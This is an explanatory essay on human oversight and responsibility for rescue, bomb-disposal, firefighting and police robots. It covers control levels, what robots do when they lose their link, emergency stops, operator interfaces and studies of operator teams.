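# Human oversight and responsibility in rescue and dangerous-mission robotics

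## The robots, the people responsible for them and what oversight requires

Dangerous-mission robots are ground, air or water robots that fire services, rescue teams, bomb squads, police and industrial emergency teams send into places too hazardous for people. They have been used in disasters for about 25 years. The American roboticist Robin Murphy took small ground robots to the rubble after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and in 2005 she used small drones to inspect buildings damaged by Hurricane Katrina, as the US National Science Foundation (NSF) recounts in *Robots to the rescue*.

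Several groups decide what such a robot does. Engineers build it and set its limits, operators drive or supervise it, commanders choose where it goes, and public bodies (legislatures, councils, regulators, agency leaders) write the rules and check its use. Human oversight means that identified people can see and understand what the robot is doing, and have both the ability and the authority to change or stop it in time.

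### The machines by task

Search robots go into gaps in collapsed buildings where a rescuer does not fit or should not crawl. After two earthquakes struck northern Venezuela on 24 June 2026, a team from Carnegie Mellon University brought snake robots, which are chains of jointed modules with a camera at the front. At one building, a dog team had detected no survivors, but infrared cameras had indicated that someone might be there. The robot went 4.5 to 6 metres into an opening and showed that nobody was there, alive or dead, according to Chaco Prensa's *Así son los robots serpiente que se usan para buscar sobrevivientes* (2026). The team found no survivors at any site it inspected, but Piacente's *Robots serpiente apoyan las labores de búsqueda y rescate tras el terremoto* (2026) reports that the negative findings helped rescuers reorganise the search. But a false all-clear sends rescuers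 away from a living person, and that is probably the main way a robot that only carries a camera can do harm.

Fire services use robots to spray water, clear debris and enter hazardous spaces (Baker, *Firefighting Robots*, 2026). People's Daily Online reported that robot dogs searched for trapped people in thick smoke at the final of a Chinese rescue-robot competition in October 2026. One was also heat-tested in a container that can reach about 140 °C (*Robotics competition drives emergency response innovation in S China's Guangzhou*, 2026).

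Bomb squads use robots to keep the technician away from the device. The operator stays behind cover, drives the robot up to a suspicious package and examines it through its camera. Route Fifty's *5 ways to help robots work together with people* (2018) cites soldiers' use of ground robots for this work as an early example of human-robot teaming.

The hazard in nuclear and chemical plants is often invisible, so a robot's other sensors matter as much as its camera. During the 2011 Fukushima emergency, Murphy was on a team that flew drones to measure radiation and inspect the damaged reactors, according to NSF.

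Police send robots into buildings ahead of officers, and these robots can physically act on people, unlike a camera used to search rubble. In June 2026 the sheriff's office in Sacramento County, California, released a video of a drone flying into a cluttered house where an armed suspect had not responded to negotiators. The pilots found the suspect in the corner of a garage and used a magnet on the drone to pull a knife from the suspect's hand, as Bindman describes in *Calif. officers attach magnet to drone, disarm suspect inside home*.

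### What the person still does

In teleoperation, a person steers the robot directly, watching the video feed, judging distances and deciding when to stop. *How Could We Model Cohesiveness in Team Social Fabric in Human-Robot Teams* (Kruijff, 2012) describes a trial at the Dortmund fire department's training centre in January 2011, where first responders drove a fully teleoperated robot through a mock tunnel accident with crashed cars, debris and victims. The responders formed a fairly accurate picture of the scene but had difficulty seeing victims inside the cars, and they showed more stress as soon as the robot was in smoke.

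Under assisted control, a person steers the robot and software handles the fine movements. With the snake robots, for example, the operator stands outside and directs where the body should go, and the system coordinates the joints to get it there, according to Chaco Prensa.

Under supervised autonomy, the robot carries out parts of the task itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. In a second trial that Kruijff describes, at an Italian fire-service training area in December 2011, a ground robot could find its own way through a smoky tunnel and report what it observed to the operator in speech. The person mainly checks the robot's work instead of steering it, and this checking does seem to help. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022) covers 16 search missions modelled on an underground robotics contest. Operators working with autonomous robots got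 better results than the robots achieved alone, and they freed robots from trouble faster. Reviewing what the robots sent back slowed the operators down, so the paper raises the option of giving each operator fewer robots.

A robot can also move between these levels. *Robot-Assisted Nuclear Disaster Response* (2022), a report on a field exercise, favours a level between teleoperation and autonomy because the operator has less driving to do and a human stays in the loop.

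"In the loop" is a vague phrase, and *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) replaces it with a test of cause and effect. A person is a "gate" if the process cannot produce a result without their contribution. A person is a "switch" if the process runs by default and they can prevent, change or override the result. If a computer acts only after a human approves, the human is a gate, and the computer waits when they do nothing. If the computer gives the human a few seconds to veto, the human is a switch, and the computer goes ahead unless they intervene.

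By this test, a teleoperator is a gate and the supervisor of an autonomous robot is a switch. One robot can have both, for instance if it waits for approval before it enters a room but picks its own path once inside. Baum and Laux also discuss emergency braking in a car, which happens too fast for anyone to correct. They count setting the braking sensitivity beforehand as a form of control, as long as someone can inspect the results and revise the setting. On that view, the limits that engineers and commanders choose before a mission are also part of its oversight.

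### The chain of command and the four groups

An emergency service puts one officer, the incident commander, in charge of the whole emergency. The commander sets objectives and decides which risks to accept. At a large incident, other officers each run a part of the scene or a function such as search, and crews under them do the work. A robot is usually part of a crew's equipment, near the bottom of this chain of command, even when its pictures go directly to the incident commander.

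The operator belongs to that crew, often alongside a mission specialist who reads the sensors or works the payload. Engineers and public bodies are outside the chain and do most of their work before or after the emergency. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a scheme for overseeing AI systems in general that fits this arrangement fairly well. Real-time oversight halts or changes a single action, which operators and commanders can do. In systemic oversight, developers watch how a system performs over many uses and redesign it. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties, which is the job of public bodies. The layers depend on each other for information. An operator who notices that a robot keeps slipping on wet steel cannot redesign its tracks during a fire, but can report the fault to the developers.

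Most research on human-robot interaction looks only at the person supervising the robot. In real missions, everyone from the highest level of command to those working on foot next to the machine needs some understanding of it and some way to direct it. Kruijff reports one of the wider studies, a 2011 exercise whose teams had a mission commander, a ground-robot operator and mission specialists in a control post, and a drone operator in the field. The researchers recorded more than 12 hours of radio traffic. The commander and the ground-robot operator talked most, and one or the other tended to take the lead. In the most effective teams, the commander always led.

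In practice the groups can overlap. After the 2017 Mexico City earthquake, Carnegie Mellon engineers operated their own snake robot. They told IEEE Spectrum in *What CMU's Snake Robot Team Learned While Searching for Mexican Earthquake Survivors* that Mexican Red Cross workers took them to the site and chose where to use the robot. The engineers used it once in three days with that team.

### Three senses of responsibility

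"Responsible" can mean having a duty, having caused an outcome, or being answerable for it. Suppose a robot knocks over a gas cylinder in a burning workshop. The operator caused the fall by steering the robot into the cylinder. An engineer had a duty to make sure the camera showed the robot's full width, but neglected that duty. The commander did not operate the robot, but sent it in knowing about the blind spot and will have to explain that choice to an inquiry.

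Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, treat duty as forward-looking and answerability as backward-looking. They argue that whoever sets the terms on which a lightly supervised software agent acts must answer for what it does, even without being at fault, because that person had an earlier chance to take precautions. Answering, in their sense, means giving other people reasons, without necessarily admitting guilt. Theories of blame differ in how far they support this argument.

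How responsible people feel is a separate matter. In an experiment on overseeing a drone, reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants with no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash.

### When oversight works

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) takes the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. It argues that to do this a person needs knowledge of the situation, power to change it, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. On this account, anyone with the first three is morally responsible for the outcome, so effective oversight is moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. It follows that a service cannot make someone morally responsible just by writing their name on a form.

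The argument is conceptual. Sterz and colleagues say that much of the link between real working conditions and their four requirements still needs empirical research. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, and the level needed depends on the setting. Gaube and colleagues, an overlapping group, later turned the requirements into practical questions about whether the information is available, whether the overseer notices and interprets it, whether the overseer has permission and skill to act, and whether any available action would help. They tried their scheme on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. None of these is a rescue, so what follows applies the requirements by analogy.

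A tracked robot might be driving itself through a smoke-filled chemical plant where a worker lies unconscious in its path. An operator outside the cordon has a stop button.

If the worker is below the camera's field of view, the operator's knowledge is the first thing to fail. The button works, but the screen shows an empty corridor, so the operator has no reason to press it. Sometimes another person has the knowledge the operator lacks. In the 2011 exercise that Kruijff reports, safety directors stood near the robots and knew the most about the surroundings, but the protocol barred them from describing those surroundings to the control post. The rule was part of the exercise, but a busy radio channel could also keep such information from the control post at a real fire.

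If the operator sees the worker and presses the stop button but a concrete wall has cut the radio link, the robot keeps driving. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-option" for a control that only seems to make a difference, and a malfunctioning stop button is one of their examples. Stopping can also be the wrong remedy, for instance if the robot halts in a doorway that is the only way out. The European Union's AI Act accounts for this by calling for a stop button, or something similar, that brings the system to a halt in a safe state.

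Self-control means being able to decide on an action and carry it out. An operator fourteen hours into a shift may see the situation clearly and have a working button but still not react. Dull work has a similar effect. Sterz and colleagues describe someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders, and conclude that such oversight is ineffective. Replacing the operator would not help, because the job itself causes the problem. They do count a reflex, such as slamming the button a split second before an injury, as a real decision.

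An alert operator may also see the worker but not stop the robot. If every stop requires a written report, for example, an operator who is unsure what the shape on the screen is may expect to have no good explanation if it turns out to be a sack. Sterz and colleagues mention that reporting duties can have this effect, though such duties otherwise tend to make people more careful. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that motivating and satisfying work could make the right intentions more likely, though designers cannot rule out bad ones.

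An operator can meet all four conditions and still lack the authority to act. For example, standing orders may allow only the commander to halt a robot, and the commander may be on another channel. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, lists "gaps between responsibility and authority" among the problems of unmanned systems. People can also have authority at a scene but be unable to control the robot. In June 2026 a delivery robot drove into a police operation in Chandler, Arizona, despite officers' warnings. The police had the authority to clear the scene, but no operator was there and they had to wait for the company to send a technician, Geo News reported in *Robot refuses to leave active SWAT scene in Arizona* (2026).

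The remaining requirement is time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also lists time among a human reviewer's needs, along with evidence, authority and a means of changing the outcome. Suppose the robot moves at 1 metre per second. The picture reaches the operator half a second late, the operator takes one second to recognise the worker and press the button, and the command takes another half second to arrive. The robot travels 2 metres before it begins to brake. If the worker came into view 1.5 metres ahead, the robot hits the worker before braking, even if the operator is well informed, alert, willing and fully authorised. At half the speed, the robot travels 1 metre during the same delays, which leaves half a metre for braking. An engineer or a commander has usually set the robot's top speed before the operator sits down.

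## What engineers decide before the robot is deployed

Before the robot is deployed, engineers decide its top speed, what it does when its radio fails, which moves its software blocks and what appears on the operator's screen. In 2009 Robin Murphy and David Woods, an expert on automation safety at Ohio State University, argued that the people who make and deploy a robot are responsible for its successes and failures. They proposed three laws for those people.

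### Three laws for designers

Murphy and Woods were replying to the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whose own three laws put the robot in charge of safety by requiring it not to harm people, to obey them and to protect itself. Murphy and Woods object that robots cannot reliably recognise people or judge their intentions, and that the law treats a robot as a product, so its owner or manufacturer is liable for what it does.

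Ohio State University's *Want Responsible Robotics?* (2009) lists Murphy and Woods's replacements for Asimov's laws of robotics. Under the first, people may not deploy a robot unless the robot and its operators together meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. A designer who follows this law starts with safety and adds the interesting software afterwards. The standard covers the whole system, so a sound machine with an unreadable screen would fail it. Murphy and Woods suggest that developers imagine what a group of expert engineers would write about their robot after an accident.

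A robot must also respond to people according to their roles, so the designer has to work out who will encounter the robot and what each person may tell it to do. It might obey its operator, ignore a hacker, and ask a superior to confirm any order that exceeds the authority of the person giving it.

The remaining law gives a robot enough independence to protect itself, provided that it can pass control smoothly to a person. In Woods's example, the robot should not drive off a ledge unless a person needs it to. The designer has to build a reflex that stops the robot at the edge, add an override, and decide who may use the override.

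Murphy and Woods offered the laws to start a debate. They supported the laws with argument and earlier research on how people work with automation, but did not compare robots built under different rules. The case for each law therefore depends on what happens to robots that lack the features it requires.

### When the link breaks

Losing the radio link is normal in rescue work. ASTM, a standards organisation, lists building materials, fallen objects and corridors among the things that weaken a rescue robot's signal. Yet Murphy and Woods complained in 2009 that returning home after losing the signal was still not a standard feature.

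A designer can make a robot that loses its signal stop and cut its power, hold its position, or go back towards the signal. Several research teams have chosen the last option. *RCAMP* (2017) presents a planner, demonstrated only in simulation, that estimates signal strength around the robot and steers it to a place with coverage. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) describes legged robots that retraced their path after a run of failed pings until the connection returned. The human supervisor could suspend this behaviour by giving a robot a fixed amount of time to explore out of range. The robots in *An Addendum to NeBula* (2025) explore without contact for a while, then stop exploring and head for a strong signal.

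Boston Dynamics chose a different default for Spot, its four-legged robot. According to the company's *Spot Instructions for Use* (2023), Spot sits down after 3 seconds without contact and turns its motors off after 8. An operator can instead switch on a function that walks the robot back along its recent path. The company's *AutoReturn Service* gives reasons for leaving this function off: it is most likely to start when nobody can supervise the robot, and if something has blocked the old path, the robot may end up in a worse place.

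The settings also conflict with each other. A separate safety timer makes the robot sit and power off even if it is on its way back. If the robot walks at 0.5 metres per second and the nearest signal is 20 metres behind it, it needs 40 seconds to return, so a 30-second timer stops it at least 5 metres short. A longer timer would let it reach the signal, but it would also allow more walking with no one in control.

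A link can fail in part, too. *ASAP-MO* (2025) describes field trials in which one communication set-up worked well for small messages such as speed commands, but images and 3D data got through only with line of sight. Without it, an operator can drive the robot but cannot see where it is going. If the robot checks its connection only by counting failed pings, it will probably carry on as normal. Designers can avoid this by having it also check that images are still reaching the operator.

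### Losing the link on a staircase

Suppose a Spot robot weighing 33 kilograms is searching a burning block of flats and loses its link halfway up a staircase, with two firefighters climbing behind it.

If a Spot robot on stairs cuts power as soon as its software emergency stop loses contact, it can no longer balance and may fall on the firefighters. Boston Dynamics originally designed Spot to cut power immediately in this situation, and later added the option of sitting first. The company's *Spot User Guide* warns that a robot falling from a height can kill, and tells people to stay at least 2 metres from the bottom of the stairs, which firefighters on a search cannot do.

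Holding still gives the link time to recover. But the robot is half a metre wide, so on a one-metre-wide staircase it leaves half a metre for people in breathing apparatus. Waiting also drains its battery, which typically lasts 90 minutes, and the steps under it may be wet or burning.

The third option is to leave the stairs, which Spot's later software does before the robot sits. The robot generally walks down unless it has already reached the top landing, according to Sphere Drones' *Boston Dynamics Spot Software Release Version 3.1*, a reseller's summary. Here, that sends it towards the firefighters while the operator cannot stop it. Going up would avoid them but could take the robot closer to the fire and further from the signal.

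Moving in either direction depends on the state of the stairs. *Training and Simulation of Quadrupedal Robot in Adaptive Stair Climbing and Descending* (2026) describes robot dogs trained in simulation to climb stairs for indoor firefighting. The training assumed intact stairs, though the paper acknowledges that a fire may damage or block them. Lenovo's *Precautions* tells operators to switch to manual control when a robot behaves abnormally on stairs, but they can't do that without a working link.

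If the robot loses contact on an empty staircase, going down is probably best, because it takes the robot off the slope and usually towards the signal. If there are people below, holding position is probably safer, at least for a minute or two. Engineers cannot rely on the robot to tell the difference, since Boston Dynamics warns that its sensors may miss moving obstacles, but they can at least make the behaviour adjustable. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Release Notes* list a service that lets developers choose what the robot does after losing contact and how long it waits first, and a setting that keeps the robot off stairs.

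### Guarded motion and the emergency stop

In guarded motion, a person drives and the robot's software blocks dangerous moves, such as hitting a wall, unless the person explicitly overrides it. Murphy and Woods note that the technology dates from the 1960s. They suspect it remained rare because it needs extra sensors, which customers who are overconfident about avoiding trouble do not want to pay for.

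*Lessons from the Field* (Lichtenfeld, Bark and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers and their partners sent a robot into a German chemical plant to open a valve after a fire in November 2024. The robot had no collision avoidance or protection against tipping over. The operators had to drive with extreme caution and took about 10 minutes to cover a short distance. The missing software explains only part of the delay, because darkness and debris would have slowed any driver.

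Guarded motion has limits. Spot normally tries to stay about 7.5 centimetres from obstacles, and the operator can add a cushion of up to 50 centimetres. With 50 centimetres on each side, a robot half a metre wide needs a gap of at least 1.5 metres, which is wider than most doorways, so operators will reduce the cushion to get through a door. The sensors also have blind spots at the rear corners, and Boston Dynamics' *Spot Arm Safety and Operations Manual* (2025) warns that obstacle avoidance does not cover the robot's arm.

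When guarded motion fails, the operator may need an emergency stop, and its reliability depends on how the signal travels. *Hector UI* (Fabian and von Stryk, 2023) presents an operator's screen for rescue robots with a stop button that uses the ordinary network. Fabian and von Stryk recommend the button only for non-critical situations because they cannot guarantee that the command will arrive. Their hardware stops work independently of the software.

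A stop device wired to Spot cuts its motor power within 0.2 seconds. Boston Dynamics puts the rate of dangerous failures at about one per million hours. At its top speed of 1.6 metres per second, the robot can travel 32 centimetres before the power goes off, and the company allows up to 1 metre in total for stopping on flat ground. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures* gives a similar figure for another robot and warns of longer distances on slopes.

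The buyer has to fit the wired stop device. If the buyer leaves a cap on the port instead, the wired stop does not work. Boston Dynamics also tells operators to use an emergency stop only when they can see the robot and everything around it, and few dangerous missions allow that.

### Who may command the robot

Without access limits, anyone on the right network could drive the robot, and two legitimate operators could send it opposite commands. Boston Dynamics' *Spot and Site Hub Security White Paper* (2024) treats restricting a robot to authorised users as a basic requirement. LTH, the engineering faculty of Lund University, explains to its users that Spot also uses a "lease", a form of ownership that one program has to release before another can take over.

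These limits can also keep out people who need to stop the robot. The police in Chandler had authority over the delivery robot in their operation but could not control it. A stop button on the robot's body partly solves this problem. Rainbow Robotics puts one on the rear of its robot, where a firefighter standing beside the robot could press it without a password or radio.

A robot can lose a setting when control passes from one operator to another, even if both are authorised. Boston Dynamics warns that if one operator switches on Spot's automatic return and a colleague then takes over, the function will not run unless the colleague switches it on again. The new operator may send the robot deep into a building, assuming it will come back. To meet Murphy and Woods's demand for smooth transfer of control, the designer would have to make the setting carry over, or at least show the new operator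 that it is off.

Murphy and Woods want designers to identify in advance the situations in which a robot should transfer control to a person. Carnegie Mellon University built software for bomb-disposal robots that drives the robot to a target the operator clicks on, keeps the operator informed, and lets the operator take control at any point. A robot also needs a way to detect that it is in trouble. The robots in *An Addendum to NeBula* compare the speed commanded by the software with their actual speed. A large enough gap means that the robot is stuck, and it tries a series of recovery moves. The designer still has to decide how many attempts it makes before it calls for a person.

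### What the operator sees

The Hector interface came out of years of robotics competitions. Fabian and von Stryk follow a scheme that sorts interfaces by whether they serve developers, end users or the public, and divides end users into operators and mission specialists. Developers need access to every sensor feed and parameter, while an operator in a smoke-filled building needs quick access to only a few. Fabian and von Stryk built a single program for both groups and hid the advanced options from end users. A second crew member can view camera pictures on a separate monitor, which improves the chance of spotting a victim.

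Each camera view shows its delay and frame rate in the corner, so an operator can see, for example, that the picture is half a second old. A dangerous sensor reading turns red and grows slightly, and important notices slide in from the top. The designers avoid pop-up windows that would cover the view.

Fabian and von Stryk changed their interface after several incidents in which an operator thought the gamepad was controlling the robot's arm when it was set to driving, and the robot bumped into things. The interface already changed colour between autonomous and remote-controlled operation, and they added another colour for working with the arm. That seems sensible, but they do not report a controlled comparison of collisions before and after. Competitions also reward speed, which they note makes operators take more risks and pay less attention to functions that prevent tipping over. An interface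 that wins competitions may therefore need changes for a mission where losing the robot means failure.

A good interface also needs a link that can carry its data. Before the chemical-plant mission, von Stryk's group at the Technical University of Darmstadt had fitted its robot with extra cameras, a laser scanner and research software. These needed a Wi-Fi link of more than 200 metres, which the team did not have time to set up. Lichtenfeld and colleagues report that the operators had to use the manufacturer's station instead, which showed three camera pictures and the position of the robot's joints. A member of the plant's crisis team sat with them and identified the right reactor and valve.

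### What first responders want to know

Ruan, Betta and colleagues (2025), in *First Responders' Perceptions of Semantic Information for Situational Awareness*, surveyed 22 emergency workers from eight countries. "Semantic information" means labels for what things are, where they are in relation to each other and what danger they pose. For example, a semantic display would label a grey cylinder in a camera picture as a gas tank 3 metres from the door.

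| Question | Average answer |
|---|---|
| Does semantic information help build situation awareness? | 3.6 out of 5 |
| Does it help predict or reduce unforeseen emergencies? | 3.9 out of 5 |
| Is it helpful if an AI assistant can understand the situation? | 4.0 out of 5 |
| How accurate must it be to be useful? | 67.8% |
| How accurate must it be for you to trust it? | 74.6% |

The accuracy figures, from the 20 people who gave a number, suggest that responders would use information that is wrong almost a third of the time. But a single percentage doesn't distinguish between mistaking a sack for a person, which wastes a few minutes, and mistaking a person for a sack, which may lead to a death. One respondent would accept any level of accuracy as long as the crew knew what it was, and designers could meet that request by showing a confidence level next to each label.

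Junior staff on the front line wanted to know about objects, distances and risks. Senior staff, who often lead teams, also wanted to know about risks, but cared more about the wider context, such as nearby medical centres and available resources. One screen for everyone would therefore give some people too much detail and others too little. Ratings of the new technology varied little between operators, supervisors, commanders and specialists. They varied more with experience, and people with over ten years in the field gave higher ratings.

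These comparisons are based on very few people. About six respondents were juniors and about seven had more than ten years' experience. Ruan and colleagues also recruited through their own professional contacts and found that most of the group already liked robots. The answers about which information people need are probably more reliable than the averages, since they match the respondents' jobs.

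Almost everyone wanted information by sight and sound. Eleven also wanted vibration, which only four currently had. Vibration could help when smoke obscures the picture or a radio drowns out the alarms.

### Heat, chemicals and recorders

If a robot breaks down inside the danger zone, the mission ends and so does the operator's oversight. Boston Dynamics rates Spot for air temperatures up to 45 °C and for dust and splashing water. The robot dog at the Guangzhou competition went into a test container that can reach about 140 °C, so robots that look similar can have very different limits.

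Operators may not know how hot the air ahead of a robot is. *Understanding Fire Through Thermal Radiation Fields for Mobile Robots* (2026) explains that thermal cameras do not directly measure the air temperature along a robot's path, so it combines thermal images with a physical model to estimate the heat between the robot and the fire. Many simulators used for testing draw flames as moving images without modelling heat, and *Fire as a Service* (2026) argues that they cannot reliably show whether a robot's hardware would survive.

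At the chemical plant, the researchers had to remove their sensor module because they had not sealed it against corrosive air and water. Researchers often leave modules unsealed so that they can change parts quickly. The manufacturer's base robot finished the job, but corrosion damaged its seals and tracks.

Removing the module also left the team with a low-quality dash cam as its only video recorder. Murphy and Woods call for robots to carry "black boxes" like those in aircraft, to help investigate accidents and find faults. Without one, investigators may be unable to tell whether the operator or the software caused a fall. Lichtenfeld and colleagues propose cheap, disposable modules that would record a mission even when the link is too weak to transmit the data.

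Who can read a robot's records also matters. According to Boston Dynamics' *Spot Privacy Notice*, Spot's owners can view its performance metrics, but its service logs remain encrypted until the company's technicians examine them. A fire service investigating an accident would need the manufacturer's help to read those logs, even if it suspected that the robot's design was at fault.

### What engineers owe to buyers and the public

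Professional codes make some of this a duty. The code of ethics of the IEEE, a professional body for electrical engineers, requires members to put public safety first, disclose dangers promptly, and be honest and realistic in their claims. Engineers use hazard analysis to settle details that such codes don't cover, such as how long a robot should wait before it sits down.

In a hazard analysis, engineers list what could go wrong and estimate how severe each harm would be and how often it might occur. For the robot on the staircase, someone could die, and weak signals in stairwells make link loss fairly likely. Engineers first try to remove the hazard by design. If they cannot, they add a safeguard, and they rely on a warning only for the remaining risk.

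Boston Dynamics assesses the risks of Spot's intended use and requires buyers to assess their own application, following the international standard ISO 12100. Requiring this of buyers is reasonable up to a point, since the manufacturer does not know whether the robot will work in a warehouse or a burning house. But a small fire brigade may not have anyone who can do the assessment.

The company openly states many of the robot's limits, including that it cannot completely eliminate failures on stairs and that a slope and debris can cause trouble together even when each is within its limit. It also prohibits using the robot to carry hazardous materials or for "life-critical applications". On a plain reading, searching for a trapped person is life-critical, so a rescue service should settle with the company whether such searches are allowed before it buys the robot.

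Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2023) warns customers in capital letters that safe use depends on following the documentation. Such a warning helps only if the operator receives it and can act on it. An instruction to keep 2 metres from the bottom of the stairs does not help a firefighter who has never seen the manual and has to climb the stairs.

### Can designers foresee a disaster?

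Murphy and Woods argue that designers should prepare for disturbances in general, because some disturbance is almost certain even though a particular one may be unpredictable. This reasoning also applies when engineers object, as they might, that it is unfair to hold them responsible for conditions they had no way of imagining.

The chemical-plant mission mostly supports them. Hardly anyone would have designed a robot to open a valve beside a reactor full of shock-sensitive gas. The team prepared for that task on site by practising on a similar valve and having the plant's locksmith shop make an extension for the robot's arm. A weak radio link and unsealed equipment held the team back, and an engineer could have expected both problems in almost any industrial fire. A lack of time and money is a better excuse for these problems than surprise, because sealing a research robot makes it slower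 to modify.

Their reply is less convincing for the staircase. Any designer can foresee that a robot will lose its link there, but the right response depends on whether someone is standing below, which the designer cannot know in advance. The designer therefore has to leave the choice to someone at the scene. Before the robot reaches the first step, the screen would show the operator that the robot will walk down if the link breaks, and would let the operator change that.

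## How operators keep control of a single robot

An operator may see on the screen that the robot will walk down the stairs if the link breaks, but still has to find out whether anyone is below. The robot's rear camera may show part of the staircase, and a firefighter in the hallway may know whether the rest is clear. Much of the operator's job is gathering this kind of information. In collapsed buildings, ground robots move only about half the time, and only 44% of what operators do directly involves navigation. Burke, Murphy and colleagues (2004) report in *Task Performance Metrics in Human-Robot Interaction* that operators spend most of their time on situation awareness, which is knowing what is around the robot, what it means and what is likely to happen next.

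### The control loop

Operating a robot is a loop of five steps: perceive, understand the surroundings, choose an action, check the result and report. Suppose a tracked robot is searching a collapsed kitchen for a missing tenant. The operator notices a grey shape at the left edge of the camera image. It could be a sleeve or a shopping bag, and the operator works out from the robot's route that it is against the outside wall. The operator turns the robot left for a better look and checks that the shape moves towards the middle of the screen. If it doesn't, a track may be slipping on wet tiles. The operator then tells the team what the shape is, where it is, and which parts of the room are still hidden.

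If the operator misjudges a turn early in the loop, the report may put a real victim on the wrong side of the building, and rescuers will dig there. Some of the team also need more than the operator's conclusions. Robin Murphy explained in an interview with UST Media, a trade publisher, that construction engineers need the robot's sensor feeds to plan how to get a survivor out, which takes 10 hours on average.

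### What the camera leaves out

A small ground robot's camera sits close to the floor and has a narrow view. With a 60-degree lens, it covers a strip only about 1.2 metres wide at a distance of 1 metre, so the robot can pass beside someone without the operator seeing them. Dust reduces visibility further. Murphy describes how people and machines stir up more dust as they move, and how concrete dust mixes with water to form an acidic slurry that corrodes cameras. During one 7-minute run at the World Trade Center in 2001, a wireless robot sent back completely black pictures for 1 minute 40 seconds. The link then failed altogether, and the team abandoned the robot.

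Video delay makes steering harder. If the robot turns at 30 degrees per second and the picture is half a second old, the robot has turned 15 degrees further than the screen shows. An operator can cope by moving the robot a little, stopping and waiting for the picture to catch up, but then every manoeuvre takes longer.

Unlike a car driver, a robot's operator can't feel a wheel sink or the vehicle start to tilt, and has to infer this from the camera picture or an instrument. After a mudslide in La Conchita, California, in 2005, a search robot lost a track within four minutes on each of its two runs, once because of a root and once because of thick carpet. The track design was mainly at fault, but carpet looks like any other flat floor on a screen, so an operator would have had little warning.

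Operators get almost all of this information by sight, so one who is tired or frightened can easily miss something. Stress can rise just when smoke obscures the image, as it did in the Dortmund trial.

### How operators use their teammates

Burke, Murphy and their colleagues watched five operators deal with these problems while driving robots through rubble in a 16-hour rescue drill in Miami. The operators had trouble fitting the robot's view into their understanding of the site and made up for it by talking to teammates. They made about four statements a minute while driving.

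The group's researchers play film of the operator and of the robot's view side by side, and trained raters code every statement using a scheme the group adapted from research on air traffic controllers. The raters record who spoke to whom, and the statement's topic, form (question, instruction, comment or answer) and purpose. If an operator told the person handling the robot's cable, "I think we've turned back towards the door," the raters would code this as a comment from operator to cable handler, about the robot's position, that conveys uncertainty. Researchers can use the codes to follow what an operator knows without interrupting the search.

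In Miami, the operators with better situation awareness talked more with their teammates about search strategy and the robot's position. They also gave more instructions and reported more of what they saw. Five operators are too few to support a firm conclusion, but Burke and colleagues describe a similar pattern in a study of 28. Operators rated high for situation awareness performed better, and those who talked more with teammates about the task found the victim more often. Talking probably improves understanding, but an operator who already understands the scene also has more to say about it, which could explain part of the link.

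### One operator or two

The Center for Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue, where Burke and Murphy worked, later argued for two people per robot. *Up from the Rubble*, which draws on three disaster responses and nine field exercises, reports that two operators working together are nine times more likely to find a victim.

"Nine times" could compare either probabilities or odds. If it compares probabilities, a lone operator can succeed at most 11% of the time, because nine times anything higher would exceed 100%. If it compares odds, as many statistical analyses do, a pair would succeed 90% of the time where a lone operator succeeds half the time. Either would be a very large benefit, larger than anything in the experiment that Matheson, Donmez and colleagues (2013) describe in *The Impact of Single-Operator Versus Team Tele-Operation of a Search Vehicle*.

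In that experiment, 24 students used a simulator to drive a vehicle that looks for chemical and radioactive hazards. Eight worked alone. The other 16 worked in pairs, with one person driving while the other read the sensors and gave directions. One mission took place in a tunnel network with a gas leak and the other in a school with three radiation sources.

The pairs finished both missions faster than lone operators and rated the system as easier to use. They did not have significantly fewer collisions or errors, and they found the work about as demanding. In the school, which had more obstacles, lone operators switched their gaze between the two screens about twice as often as both members of a pair combined.

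Matheson and colleagues suggest that everyone may have slowed down to avoid collisions. That is plausible, but with eight lone operators and eight pairs, the experiment could also have missed a moderate difference in collisions. The students had only 15 minutes of training, and a trained driver might gain less from a partner. For now, the safest conclusion is that a second person saves time. The claim that pairs find many more victims depends on the field data.

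A partner is probably more useful if both people can see the robot's camera view. Burke (2006), in *RSVP*, tested this with 25 pairs of rescue workers at training exercises in California and New Jersey. The pairs searched a confined space in a rubble pile for mannequins, sometimes with the view available to both partners and sometimes without. Burke concluded that sharing the view may improve performance, but the result was only borderline significant and the two sites differed. *RSVP* (2007), a paper on the same pairs, reports that being able to see each other made no significant difference. If that holds up, the second person could work from wherever they are most useful, as long as they can see the camera view.

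### Pilot, mission specialist and flight director

A drone can fall on someone if its crew loses attention for a moment, so drone crews divide the work more formally. After Hurricane Katrina, researchers spent eight days flying a small unmanned helicopter around damaged buildings, often 1 to 3 metres from the walls, and concluded that the job took three people. The pilot only flies the drone. The mission specialist works the camera and decides what to photograph. The flight director is the safety officer and watches the whole scene for hazards the other two have not noticed, such as a power line or a passer-by.

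The mission specialist on a small drone team has often had to look at the pilot's screen and ask the pilot to move the camera. That screen also shows battery voltage, flight time and distance from home, which only the pilot needs. For *Mission Specialist Human-Robot Interaction in Micro Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Peschel (2012) built a separate tablet interface that let the specialist control the camera directly.

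Peschel tested it in two field studies with 26 experts on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear emergencies. None of them had worked with drones before. In 52 trials, they inspected a staged derailment of a chemical train, looking for particular objects, assessing what they saw and taking pictures.

In the smaller, exploratory study, participants took more pictures and felt more capable in their role with a passive display than with the new interface, and their stress was similar with both. The tablet had not given them enough visual feedback, and Peschel recommended adding more and reducing the drone's delay. By contrast, the main study favoured the new interface. Most participants reported more confidence and comfort when they controlled the camera themselves and talked to the pilot, and they thought that both they and the team performed better.

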